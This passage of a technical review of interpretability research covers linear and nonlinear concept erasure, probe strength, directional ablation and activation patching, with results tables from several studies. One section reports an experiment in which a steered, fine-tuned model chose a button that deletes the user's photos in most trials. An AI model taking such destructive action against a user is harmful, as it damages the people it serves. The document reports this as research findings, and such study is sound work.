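| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Linear classifier | Separate polynomial classifier | Neural network |
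|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 54 | 98 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 55 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 61 | 98 | 97 |

After erasure with the linear kernel, a linear classifier predicted gender with close to chance accuracy, while a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97 percent. Gonen and Goldberg's experiment did not include this comparison between linear and nonlinear classifiers.

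The nonlinear kernels did no better against the neural network. They gave some protection against the classifier used in the erasure, but not against others. Even after erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings predicted gender with 98 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel, and each choice of settings, defines different features, so removing gender from one set need not remove it from another. The approximate conversion may also leave some gender information behind, which would help explain why a Laplace classifier was still 75 percent accurate after erasure with the same kernel.

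Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also point out, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, that the deletion is linear within the feature space, so a nonlinear classifier in the same space may still recover the class. In the example, the deletion sets the third coordinate to zero, leaving (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), but the product of the first two coordinates still gives the class.

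The kernel erasures did little damage to the word vectors. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. But a neural network could still recover gender almost perfectly, so we can't infer from this how much damage complete removal would do.

### Matching whole distributions

If the edited vectors have the same distribution in every class, not just the same average, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict the class better than chance. Several recent methods are designed to meet this stronger condition.

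In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the class distributions match. In the example, deleting the first coordinate is enough, because both classes then consist of (0, 1) and (0, −1) in equal numbers. This discards half of the vector, including any other information in that coordinate. Their best version applies LEACE first, because matching distributions alone was poor at removing strong linear signals.

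Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, the sum is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to make their outputs less dependent on gender while keeping them strongly dependent on the original vector and, where available, on the task labels.

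Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns a vector h into an erased vector z, and a decoder that rebuilds h from z and the concept's value c. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. If the decoder can rebuild h perfectly, z must contain everything in h that c doesn't supply. If z is also independent of c, it contains nothing about the concept. In the example, let c be 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The encoder can keep z = h₁, and the decoder can output (z, cz). This recovers all four vectors exactly, and z is equally often 1 and −1 in each class.

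The table compares results on Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. All the methods started from BERT's vectors. The figures are the percentage accuracy of new classifiers trained after erasure. FaRM is an earlier nonlinear method that disperses the vectors within each class.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
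| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| Matched distributions, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Matched distributions, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who put chance accuracy for gender at 53.5 percent, and the last three from Simai and colleagues. The two groups used different classifiers and settings, so small differences between their results mean little. Every method did some damage, and removing the last few points of gender accuracy could greatly reduce profession accuracy. Reducing the number of dimensions from 150 to 50 lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4.

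### What the guarantees cover

Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and independence are enough to erase a concept completely without unnecessary loss, but not that training will achieve either. Their proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption made the results only slightly worse.

Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies. Suppose half the people are nurses, of whom 90 percent are women, and half are surgeons, of whom 10 percent are women. Someone who knows only a person's profession can then guess their gender correctly 90 percent of the time. Any erasure method that reduces gender prediction to chance must therefore also remove information about profession. If a classifier can still predict profession well after the erasure, some information about gender must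 remain.

Akbari and colleagues argue that the amount of profession information lost when gender is erased depends more on how a model entangles the two concepts than on their connection in the world. With vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and with profession labels available, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to near chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. The choice of model matters, but the link between gender and profession in the data still limits how much profession information any method can preserve.

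*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes a function that guarantees perfect erasure if the vectors take only finitely many values and their distribution is known. That distribution may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

None of these results shows that a language model uses the gender information that survives linear erasure. GloVe vectors are not activations in a running model, and the researchers in the biography experiments trained new classifiers on BERT's vectors. Canby, Davies and colleagues distinguish information that someone could train a model to use from information the model already uses in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024).

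One way to test whether a model uses a nonlinearly encoded concept is to change the concept and see whether the answer changes too. Suppose the product of two coordinates determines the class, and a model receives (1, 1) and gives the answer for class A. Changing the sign of the second coordinate gives (1, −1), which belongs to class B. If the answer changes, the model may be using the product or only the second coordinate. Changing both signs of the original input distinguishes these possibilities. The result, (−1, −1), still belongs to class A, so a model that uses the product will keep its original answer, while one that uses only the second coordinate will change it.

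Researchers don't know the formula for a concept in real activations, so they would have to proceed by removal:

1. Erase the concept linearly, check that a nonlinear probe can still read it, and record the behaviour.
2. Remove the nonlinear trace as well, and check that several kinds of newly trained nonlinear probe fail.
3. Compare any further drop in performance with the drop from a control edit that does similar damage to other information.

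If nonlinear erasure reduces the behaviour further and the control doesn't, that would be good evidence that the model used the nonlinear trace. If the behaviour survives, the null result is stronger than one obtained after linear erasure alone. The control is essential because nonlinear edits can be destructive. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability (2024)*, more powerful interventions may do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the concept.

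This test requires an erasure method whose output the model can still use. A projection leaves a vector in the model's original space, so the next layer can process it. Obliviator and the encoder from Simai and colleagues both produce vectors in a new space, but Simai and colleagues also provide a decoder that maps vectors back. If the decoder rebuilds every vector with the same concept value, the result no longer depends on the original value. In the example, decoding with c = 1 gives (z, z), so every vector is in class A.

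Simai and colleagues used a related edit to make Qwen2.5-7B's text less toxic. They added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for two concept values, because repeatedly replacing the whole activation can accumulate reconstruction errors. They made the edit at the last layer to control the output, so their experiment doesn't test whether middle layers use a nonlinear trace.

### Linear and nonlinear edits to grammatical number

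Canby and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model uses the information it encodes, in their case grammatical number. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They then edited the vector at the masked position to remove or reverse the subject's number.

For the nonlinear edits, they trained a neural network probe and shifted the vector slightly until the probe predicted the opposite grammatical number. Such a shift might change one probe's prediction without changing the information the rest of BERT can use, so they evaluated it with separate probes trained on different sentences. Completeness measures how fully these probes detect the intended change, and selectivity measures how little the other noun's number changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

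| Edit at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear removal (iterative nullspace projection) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

At most strengths, the linear reversal made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. The nonlinear edits could cause as many errors, but only at strengths that also disturbed the other noun's number more. These results from BERT's last layer therefore give little reason to think that the model depends on a nonlinear encoding of the subject's number.

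In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear reversals were more reliable than the linear one. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number more linearly towards the output. But they measured the effect on verb choice only for edits at the last layer, so they didn't show that BERT uses a nonlinear form in earlier layers. Running BERT onward from the edits to those layers and measuring its verb choice would test this.

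The low completeness of linear removal is also hard to interpret. An English noun is singular or plural, so no real sentence produces a vector without grammatical number. The evaluation probes' training data contained no such vectors, and the probes may have produced confident predictions for that reason.

### How strong a probe should be

A nonlinear probe can also find a concept that the model never computed. Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier example store two bits of the input, with 1 for a zero and −1 for a one. Their product is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. A probe with two neurons can predict parity perfectly, although the model has only copied its input. With enough neurons and training data, a probe could compute many things that follow from the text, whether or not the model computes them.

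Testing the probe on new examples guards against overfitting, but not against a probe that learns to calculate the answer itself. Akbari and colleagues note that functions of unlimited complexity can make two independent quantities look related in a finite sample. Such a function will fail on new data, but a probe that has learned to calculate parity will be right on new data too.

Using only linear probes reduces this risk, and they deserve special weight because attention heads and MLP neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the normalised vector, much as a linear probe does. But the model then applies nonlinear steps, and an activation in an early layer goes through many of them before the output, so a linear probe can miss information that the model can use.

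How powerful a probe should be depends on the claim being tested. A weak probe gives more convincing evidence that the model has already computed parity, because it is less able to compute parity itself. A probe used to show that an erasure has made parity unavailable should be at least as powerful as the layers that follow. Those layers could compute parity from the two stored bits even if the model had not done so before the erasure, so a null result from a weaker probe would be inconclusive.

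Besides a probe's accuracy, researchers can report how much effort it needs to extract a concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure this with minimum description length, which is higher when the concept is harder to extract. For gender in the biographies, it rose from 2.7 to 192.2 kilobits when they matched the distributions and kept 150 dimensions. FaRM reached 236.9 kilobits, but its probe was also more accurate, at 58.8 percent compared with 55.9, so the two measures rank the methods differently.

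A probe can also do computations that the model's remaining layers cannot. In the Mamba model that still solved parity after Jiang's linear erasure, a large nonlinear probe might calculate parity in a way that the remaining normalisation and output step cannot, in which case the probe's success would not explain the model's correct answers.

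## Three behavioural directions removed, with no effect, part of the effect and most of it

Even completely erasing a concept can't change a behaviour that the model wasn't showing. Three studies illustrate how much the result depends on the behaviour the researcher starts with. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, removed a direction for text about pain, and 24 of 25 models replied much as before. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, removed a direction for the language of a passage, and part of an effect disappeared. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a direction for asking a clarifying question, and most of those questions disappeared.

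| | Tagliabue and colleagues | Mazaheri | Jalal-Kamali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Behaviour before removal | Replies without distress | Wrong answers caused by a patch | Clarifying questions on 21 and 23 of 50 requests |
| Where the direction was removed | Every layer | One layer, from the patch | Every layer |
| Share of the behaviour lost | None visible in 24 models | 19 to 46 percent | 57 and 78 percent |

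### A behaviour that was not there to remove

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and control sentences about topics such as fear, anger and neutral events. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the controls' main directions of variation from the difference. The resulting direction separated pain sentences from controls in every model, with a ROC-AUC between 0.93 and 1.00. Adding it to the residual stream during neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, made all 25 models write about worthlessness and failure.

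To test removal, they used 100 hostile conversations in which a user insults the model, for example, or keeps rejecting its work. These came from the five kinds of conversation with the highest coordinates along the direction, so there was something in the activations to delete. In the main version of the test, they edited the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

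W' = W − vvᵀW

which removes the component along v from everything the matrix writes. This has the same effect as directional ablation at every layer.

Tagliabue and colleagues then checked the deletion by measuring the coordinate along v at each layer while the models wrote their replies. It was zero at every layer after the weight edit, and close to zero after a similar edit that removed several pain directions together. The variants that edited activations during the run did not bring it to zero, and one that removed a different direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40 percent. All the methods gave the same null result, so without this check they would have seemed to confirm one another. The researchers put more trust in the two edits that passed.

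The remaining problem is that the models expressed little or no distress before the edit. They mostly agreed with the user or stated that AI has no human feelings, so a count of expressions of distress had little or no room to fall. The same floor effect would occur in a painkiller trial if none of the patients were in pain. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore conclude only that removing the direction doesn't change these particular replies.

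Another of their experiments has an even clearer floor. A version of Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned to stop it from automatically denying that it has feelings, had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. It chose deletion in 75 percent of trials when they added the pain direction, and in 0 of 560 trials in hostile conversations where they added nothing. Removing the direction from those conversations could not have lowered the rate, even if the direction does affect the choice, because the rate was already zero.

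A better test would use a behaviour that the models already show, so that ablation could reduce it. The sentences that defined the direction ended in "I feel:", and the models completed the ones describing pain with words for distress. Ablating the direction could show whether those completions depend on it. The researcher could also measure word probabilities, which can change even when the generated text stays the same. For example, after sentences about an injury that doesn't hurt, the models tended to write "nothing", but "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after ordinary control sentences.

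The result is still informative despite the floor, because the replies could have changed in other ways. They did in Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. None of its 100 unedited replies did this, and removing a fear, negative-emotion or random direction produced no such replies. Removing one pain direction produced 6, removing another produced 17, and removing both produced 26. For the other 24 models, the null result is some evidence that their usual replies to hostility don't depend on the direction, but it isn't evidence about distress they might express in other circumstances.

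### Part of the effect of a patch

Mazaheri avoided this floor by first causing the behaviour and then trying to remove it. Each prompt contains a table that pairs four languages with symbols, then a passage in one of those languages, and asks for the symbol paired with the passage's language. If the passage is in Japanese and the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V, the right answer is K.

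Mazaheri then runs a second prompt, the donor, which has a Swedish passage and a different table. He copies the donor's residual stream at the final positions into the first run. If this transfers the language, the model should look up Swedish in the first prompt's table and answer V. Copying could also produce V by chance if it only disrupts the model, so Mazaheri subtracts the average rate of the other wrong symbols from the rate of V. At layer 39 the difference was between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on how the prompts were paired.

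Mazaheri then deleted the donor language's direction from the copied activations. This direction came from the Jacobian lens, as Wang and Reid's did for their looped models. The table shows how much each deletion at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted wrong answer, as a range over three pairings.

| Removed from the patch | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|
| Donor language's direction | 0.113 to 0.193 |
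| Only the part at right angles to the other 19 languages | 0.127 to 0.213 |
| Random direction, removing the same length | −0.013 to 0.007 |
| Another language's direction, average | −0.017 to 0.015 |
| Another language's direction, most harmful | 0.014 to 0.042 |

The 20 language directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so deleting the Swedish direction also deletes something that all the languages share. The model might need that shared part to identify any language, and the wrong-language controls test this possibility. If it were true, deleting another language's direction, such as Finnish, should do similar damage, but these deletions had almost no effect on average.

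In the second row of the table, Mazaheri deleted only what is specific to the donor's language and still got the full drop. The deleted vector had an average length of 9.5, almost the same as the 9.6 for the wrong languages, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The drop also grew with the share of the direction removed, from 0.062 for a quarter to 0.188 for all of it, while the controls stayed flat.

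At least half of the patch's effect survived the deletion. Mazaheri could not identify what carried this remainder, and therefore writes that the behaviour "runs through" the direction, not that the direction mediates it. The copied activations may have encoded the language in other directions too, or later layers may have recomputed it, since the direction was deleted at only one layer. The share of the effect that the deletion removed is also uncertain. At layer 42 it was 37 percent with one pairing of prompts and 19 percent with another. The experiment measures what a patch transfers, so the share may differ when a model reads its own passage without a patch.

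Mazaheri also shows how to check for a floor. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 39 with an average lowered accuracy at naming the language from 0.98 to 0.38, but did not lower accuracy on a control question, whether the passage contained a question mark. This contrast would mean little if nothing could lower the control score. Setting the output of that layer's MLP to zero did lower it, by 0.22, and left both language tasks unchanged.

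Counting only changed answers can hide an effect, much as a floor on the measure can. When Mazaheri copied only the attention output of layer 39, the predicted wrong answer newly appeared in 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 for the whole residual stream. The patch still reliably raised the predicted symbol's score relative to the other wrong symbols, but not enough to make it the model's answer.

### Most of the clarifying questions

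Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests, each with a slightly inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Without intervention, the model answered 58 of them and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question, which Jalal-Kamali calls derailing. A panel of six language models labelled the responses by majority vote.

The direction was the average activation before derailed responses minus the average before the other responses, both taken at the last prompt token in layer 40. Jalal-Kamali fitted it on 50 requests, removed it at all 80 layers, and counted derailed responses to the other 50. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the two halves, so that every request was used once for testing.

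| Test half | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Since every request went through all three conditions, Jalal-Kamali could use McNemar's exact test, which ignores the requests whose label stayed the same. In the first half, 14 responses stopped derailing and 2 started. If the ablation had no systematic effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is

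2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.004

where 1, 16 and 120 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one or two heads in 16 tosses. In the second half, 18 responses stopped derailing and none started, which has a probability of about 0.000008.

The random direction is an informative control because removing it changed the output. The wording changed in 42 of 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, but only four labels changed in the first half and none in the second. So the model can produce different text and still make the same choice between asking and answering. The control is incomplete because each half had only one random direction, and Jalal-Kamali matched its length but not how much the activations vary along it. Matching the length has no effect in an ablation, which always uses a vector of length one.

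The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so some of the 9 and 5 surviving derailments could come from error in estimating the direction from 50 examples. Others could come from redundancy, or from requests so unclear that the model would ask about them for other reasons. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not produced any of the responses, predicted derailment with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the large model. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be ambiguity in the request.

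### When zero still means "present"

A behaviour may also survive because directional ablation sets the concept's coordinate to zero, which can be closer to its value when the concept is present than when it is absent. Suppose the coordinate is 1 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent. A later neuron that activates whenever the coordinate is above the midpoint, −0.5, will still activate after the ablation, so texts with the concept will produce the same behaviour as before.

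| Replacement value | Text with the concept | Text without it | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2 | Responds only to the concept |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Responds to both |
| Average over both kinds of text, equally common | −0.5 | −0.5 | At its threshold |
| Average over texts without the concept | −2 | −2 | Responds to neither |

The refit check can't detect this fault. Zero ablation gives texts with and without the concept the same coordinate along this direction, so a new probe can't use it to distinguish them. But the model now treats every text as if it had the concept.

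Mean ablation fixes this if it uses the neutral mean, which is the average over texts that lack the concept. Here, the edit moves a text with the concept from 1 to the neutral mean of −2, well onto the "absent" side. The average over all texts is not a safe substitute. If four fifths of the texts contain the concept, that average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, which is further onto the "present" side than zero.

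A researcher who has already used zero ablation can check how the model behaves on texts without the concept. In this example, the ablation raises the coordinate of those texts from −2 to 0, so the model should start to show the behaviour on them.

Jalal-Kamali set the coordinate to zero, as did Tagliabue and colleagues. The projections in *The Pain Axis* are standardised, so a value of 0 there means the average conversation rather than a coordinate of zero. They therefore don't show which side of the midpoint a coordinate of zero is on. For the language direction, the choice of zero seems to have made little difference. In one variant, Mazaheri removed only the difference between the donor's coordinate and the original prompt's, which leaves the original value in place instead of zero. The rate of the predicted answer fell by 0.138, within the range for zero ablation.

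### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can also change behaviour when the model doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for patches that replace an activation's coordinate along one direction with its value from another prompt. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as

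y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third value affects the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the coordinate along v from an input of 5 adds (2, 2, 0), so they become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The information about the other input came from the disconnected value, and the patch wrote it into the dormant value, which affects the output.

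Directional ablation fails on this network too. Deleting v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is −1 + 1 = 0. The output is also 0 for every other input, so the ablation seems to show that the network depends entirely on v. Replacing the coordinate along v with an average doesn't help, because the output is still the same for every input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The eighth MLP layer lies between the heads that mark which name to avoid and the name mover heads, but it contributes very little to the task. They trained a direction in that layer so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers then removed the part of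 the direction that has no effect on the output and patched along the rest.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

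A fall of more than 100 percent means the wrong name leads on average, and a negative value means the right name's lead grew. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its own. One direction in the MLP layer had a large effect even though patching the whole layer had none, which is also suspicious.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". They regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that a fall in the logit difference can mislead, because a model that goes from 50.5 to 50.25 percent confidence loses about half of its logit difference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that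 several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction came from a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work for any others.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test also rejects the right direction in the copying network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the full effect. But Makelov and colleagues scale the shortened vector to length one, which raises the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues expected the scaling to make the loss larger.) The test still fails in this network, because the misleading direction has the same effective part and also passes. The network outputs a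 single number, so only one direction can affect the output, and the test can't distinguish a right direction from a wrong one. An MLP layer that writes to 768 dimensions doesn't have this limitation.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the mathematics. Wu and colleagues see such directions as facts about how the network represents information, since natural activations often vary in ways that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in the copying network, where rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction the one that does the copying. But in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, and they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer on such a path contains two real signals that cancel exactly.

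All three of the 2026 studies edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. The pain direction may still be dormant by their definition, which is that exchanging its natural values between prompts changes almost nothing, although other values can change the output. Tagliabue and colleagues changed the models' writing with vectors about 0.6 times as long as the residual stream, and in the button experiment most choices stayed close to normal at half the usual strength. Exchanging the direction's natural values between hostile and neutral conversations would test whether it has any effect at those values.

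## When a failed ablation counts against a representation claim

An ablation that changes nothing can cast doubt on three claims: that the activations encode the concept, that the model uses the part the researcher removed, and that the model uses the concept at all. The table shows which claim each main null result bears on.

| Study | Removed | Where | What survived | Claim in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
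| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Three name mover heads | Layers 9 and 10 | 95 percent of the right name's lead | Use of these heads, weakly, because other heads compensated |
| McGrath and colleagues, factual recall | One attention layer | Last prompt position | More of the answer's logit than the layer's direct effect would suggest | Use of this layer, weakly, because later layers responded |
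| Jiang, parity and permutations | The probe's direction | Last layer | At least 95 percent of above-chance accuracy | Use of this direction |
| Elazar and colleagues, BERT | Linear traces of phrase boundaries | Last layer | Word prediction | Use of the concept in the last layer |
| Zhang and colleagues, galaxy model | The head that best encodes extent | First block | Redshift predictions | Use of this head |
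| Wang and Reid, Ouro | One concept direction | Second of four loops | All 42 correct answers | Use of this direction in that loop, weakly, because later loops probably rebuilt it |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, word vectors | Linear traces of gender | Whole vector | Gender, for a neural network probe | None, because no model was running |
| Tagliabue and colleagues, 24 of 25 models | Pain direction | Every layer | Replies without distress | Use of this direction in such replies, but not in expressing distress |

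None of these results is evidence against the model encoding the concept, and none comes close to testing whether the model uses the concept anywhere and in any form. Even linear erasure can fail to test this, as it did with the Mamba model that still solved parity afterwards.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and other claims need other tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes four properties of an attention head. The head is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and decodable if a probe can read the task label from it. It is reversible if restoring its original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage. It is transferable if moving its activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation redirects the answer. As the title indicates, a head can have the first three properties without the fourth, so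 a failed transfer doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

How much a null result counts against a representation claim also depends on how representation is defined. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding defines it relative to a task, so a null result on that task counts directly against the claim. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city. On Yetman's view, a null result on one task counts less against the claim, because the same activation may matter in another.

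### Effects with two sufficient causes

In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual account of causation, an event E depends on C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. An ablation tests whether E still happens without C. In the example of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, suppose instead that both rocks arrive at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking depends on neither. Lewis later pointed out that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. By that standard, a null ablation shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on the removed part, but that part may still have been a cause.

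Philosophers call this case simultaneous overdetermination. In preemption, by contrast, one cause acts and prevents the other from acting, as in the original version, where Suzy's rock arrives first. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) classifies GPT-2's backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

Preemption and overdetermination call for different experiments. Under preemption, removing the active cause makes the backup start contributing, so a researcher can find the backup by measuring what changes. Under overdetermination, both causes already contribute and removing one need not change the other, so the researcher has to search over sets of parts to find which ones to remove together. Mueller therefore expects preemption to be easier to discover, and writes that ordinary ablation would find the active cause. But ordinary ablation finds the active cause only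 if the backup is partial. If the backup is complete, removing the active cause leaves the output unchanged, and the researcher has to measure the active cause's direct effect instead.

Ahmad and colleagues' results fit neither description well. Most of the later units that responded were already counteracting the main neurons in the intact model, so they were not inactive backups. But the results also show something like redundancy. In the three models where two neurons carried the verdict, disturbing both affected the later units more than disturbing either one, and at some strengths the effect exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still supplies when they disturb only the other.

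Saturation can produce overdetermination in a network. Suppose a neuron's output is a logistic function of its input, and the input is −1 with neither of two sources present and rises by 3 for each one added. The output is 0.27 with neither source, 0.88 with one and 0.99 with both. Removing one source lowers the output by 0.11, while removing both lowers it by 0.72. A researcher who removes components one at a time and keeps only those with an effect above 0.2 would discard both sources. Mueller uses this kind of case to answer the objection that overdetermination matters only for all-or-nothing causes. Effects in a network are continuous, but researchers often apply a cutoff that makes them all-or-nothing.

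Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so each one makes some measurable difference. Yavuz's later result comes close, since intervening on either of two separate sets of neurons could often change a model's preferred answer. But Yavuz wrote new values into those neurons, which doesn't show that both sets contribute to the answer when the model runs normally.

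A model can also store information redundantly without using every copy. In Jiang's example, a value is stored twice, as (y, y). If the next layer reads only the second copy, deleting the first correctly gives a null result. If the next layer responds whenever either copy is 1, both copies are causes and the null result is misleading. A refitted probe can still recover the value in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Deleting only the second copy does, because the behaviour breaks in the first case and survives in the second. If the behaviour survives both single deletions, the researcher still has to delete both copies together, because a layer that reads neither would give the same results.

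### Concepts that affect a middle step but not the answer

The last step in a causal chain may also not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a concept direction can control an intermediate step of a model's computation even though removing the direction doesn't change the answer.

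Mueller found a case where measuring only the model's answer had hidden earlier steps. An earlier study had traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The resulting circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of the features that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search, using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the final prediction, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences. A researcher whose ablation leaves the answer unchanged can likewise check whether it changed a later activation that the answer is known to depend on.

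Mueller's main proposal is to test in both directions, counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it where it is normally inactive produces the behaviour. Millière and Buckner describe a similar experiment on BERT, in which researchers pushed the vector at a masked verb towards "inside a relative clause" in one run and towards "outside" in another. If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb form, one push should increase agreement errors and the other should reduce them. However, Makelov and colleagues showed that an added signal can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

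Because testing every combination of components is not feasible, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the removed set. More varied text can also help distinguish components that look interchangeable. A detector for geographical terms and one for political terms may both raise the probability of country names, and so look interchangeable on election news but not on text about rivers. Mueller also recommends building small models with known overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can check whether their methods detect them.

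### Why patching can succeed where ablation fails

Testing in both directions can give conflicting answers even when no component repairs anything. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives this for a simplified network that adds up the contributions of several carriers, such as heads or MLPs. The network answers A if its total score is positive and B if it is negative. Let a_i be carrier i's strength on a given input, and b_i its fixed influence on the score. For an input x_B that should get the answer B, the two interventions change the score by

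patching from x_A: b_i × (a_i(x_A) − a_i(x_B))

ablation: −b_i × a_i(x_B)

Patching depends on how much the carrier differs between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the carrier's level on x_B. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Suppose three carriers each contribute 1 to the score on x_A and −0.5 on x_B, and the rest of the network contributes 0.5 on both. The score on x_B is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the answer is B. Patching any one carrier from x_A adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, so the score is −0.5 and the answer stays the same. Mean ablation also leaves the answer unchanged, because replacing one carrier's contribution with the average of 1 and −0.5 raises the score only to −0.25. Removing all three carriers raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer.

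After all three are gone, x_A also has a score of 0.5. The network can no longer distinguish the two inputs, but it still answers x_A correctly. In the simplified network, whenever an ablation gives both inputs the same score, exactly one of them gets the wrong answer. A researcher who tests only inputs like x_A would report a null result even though the removal was complete.

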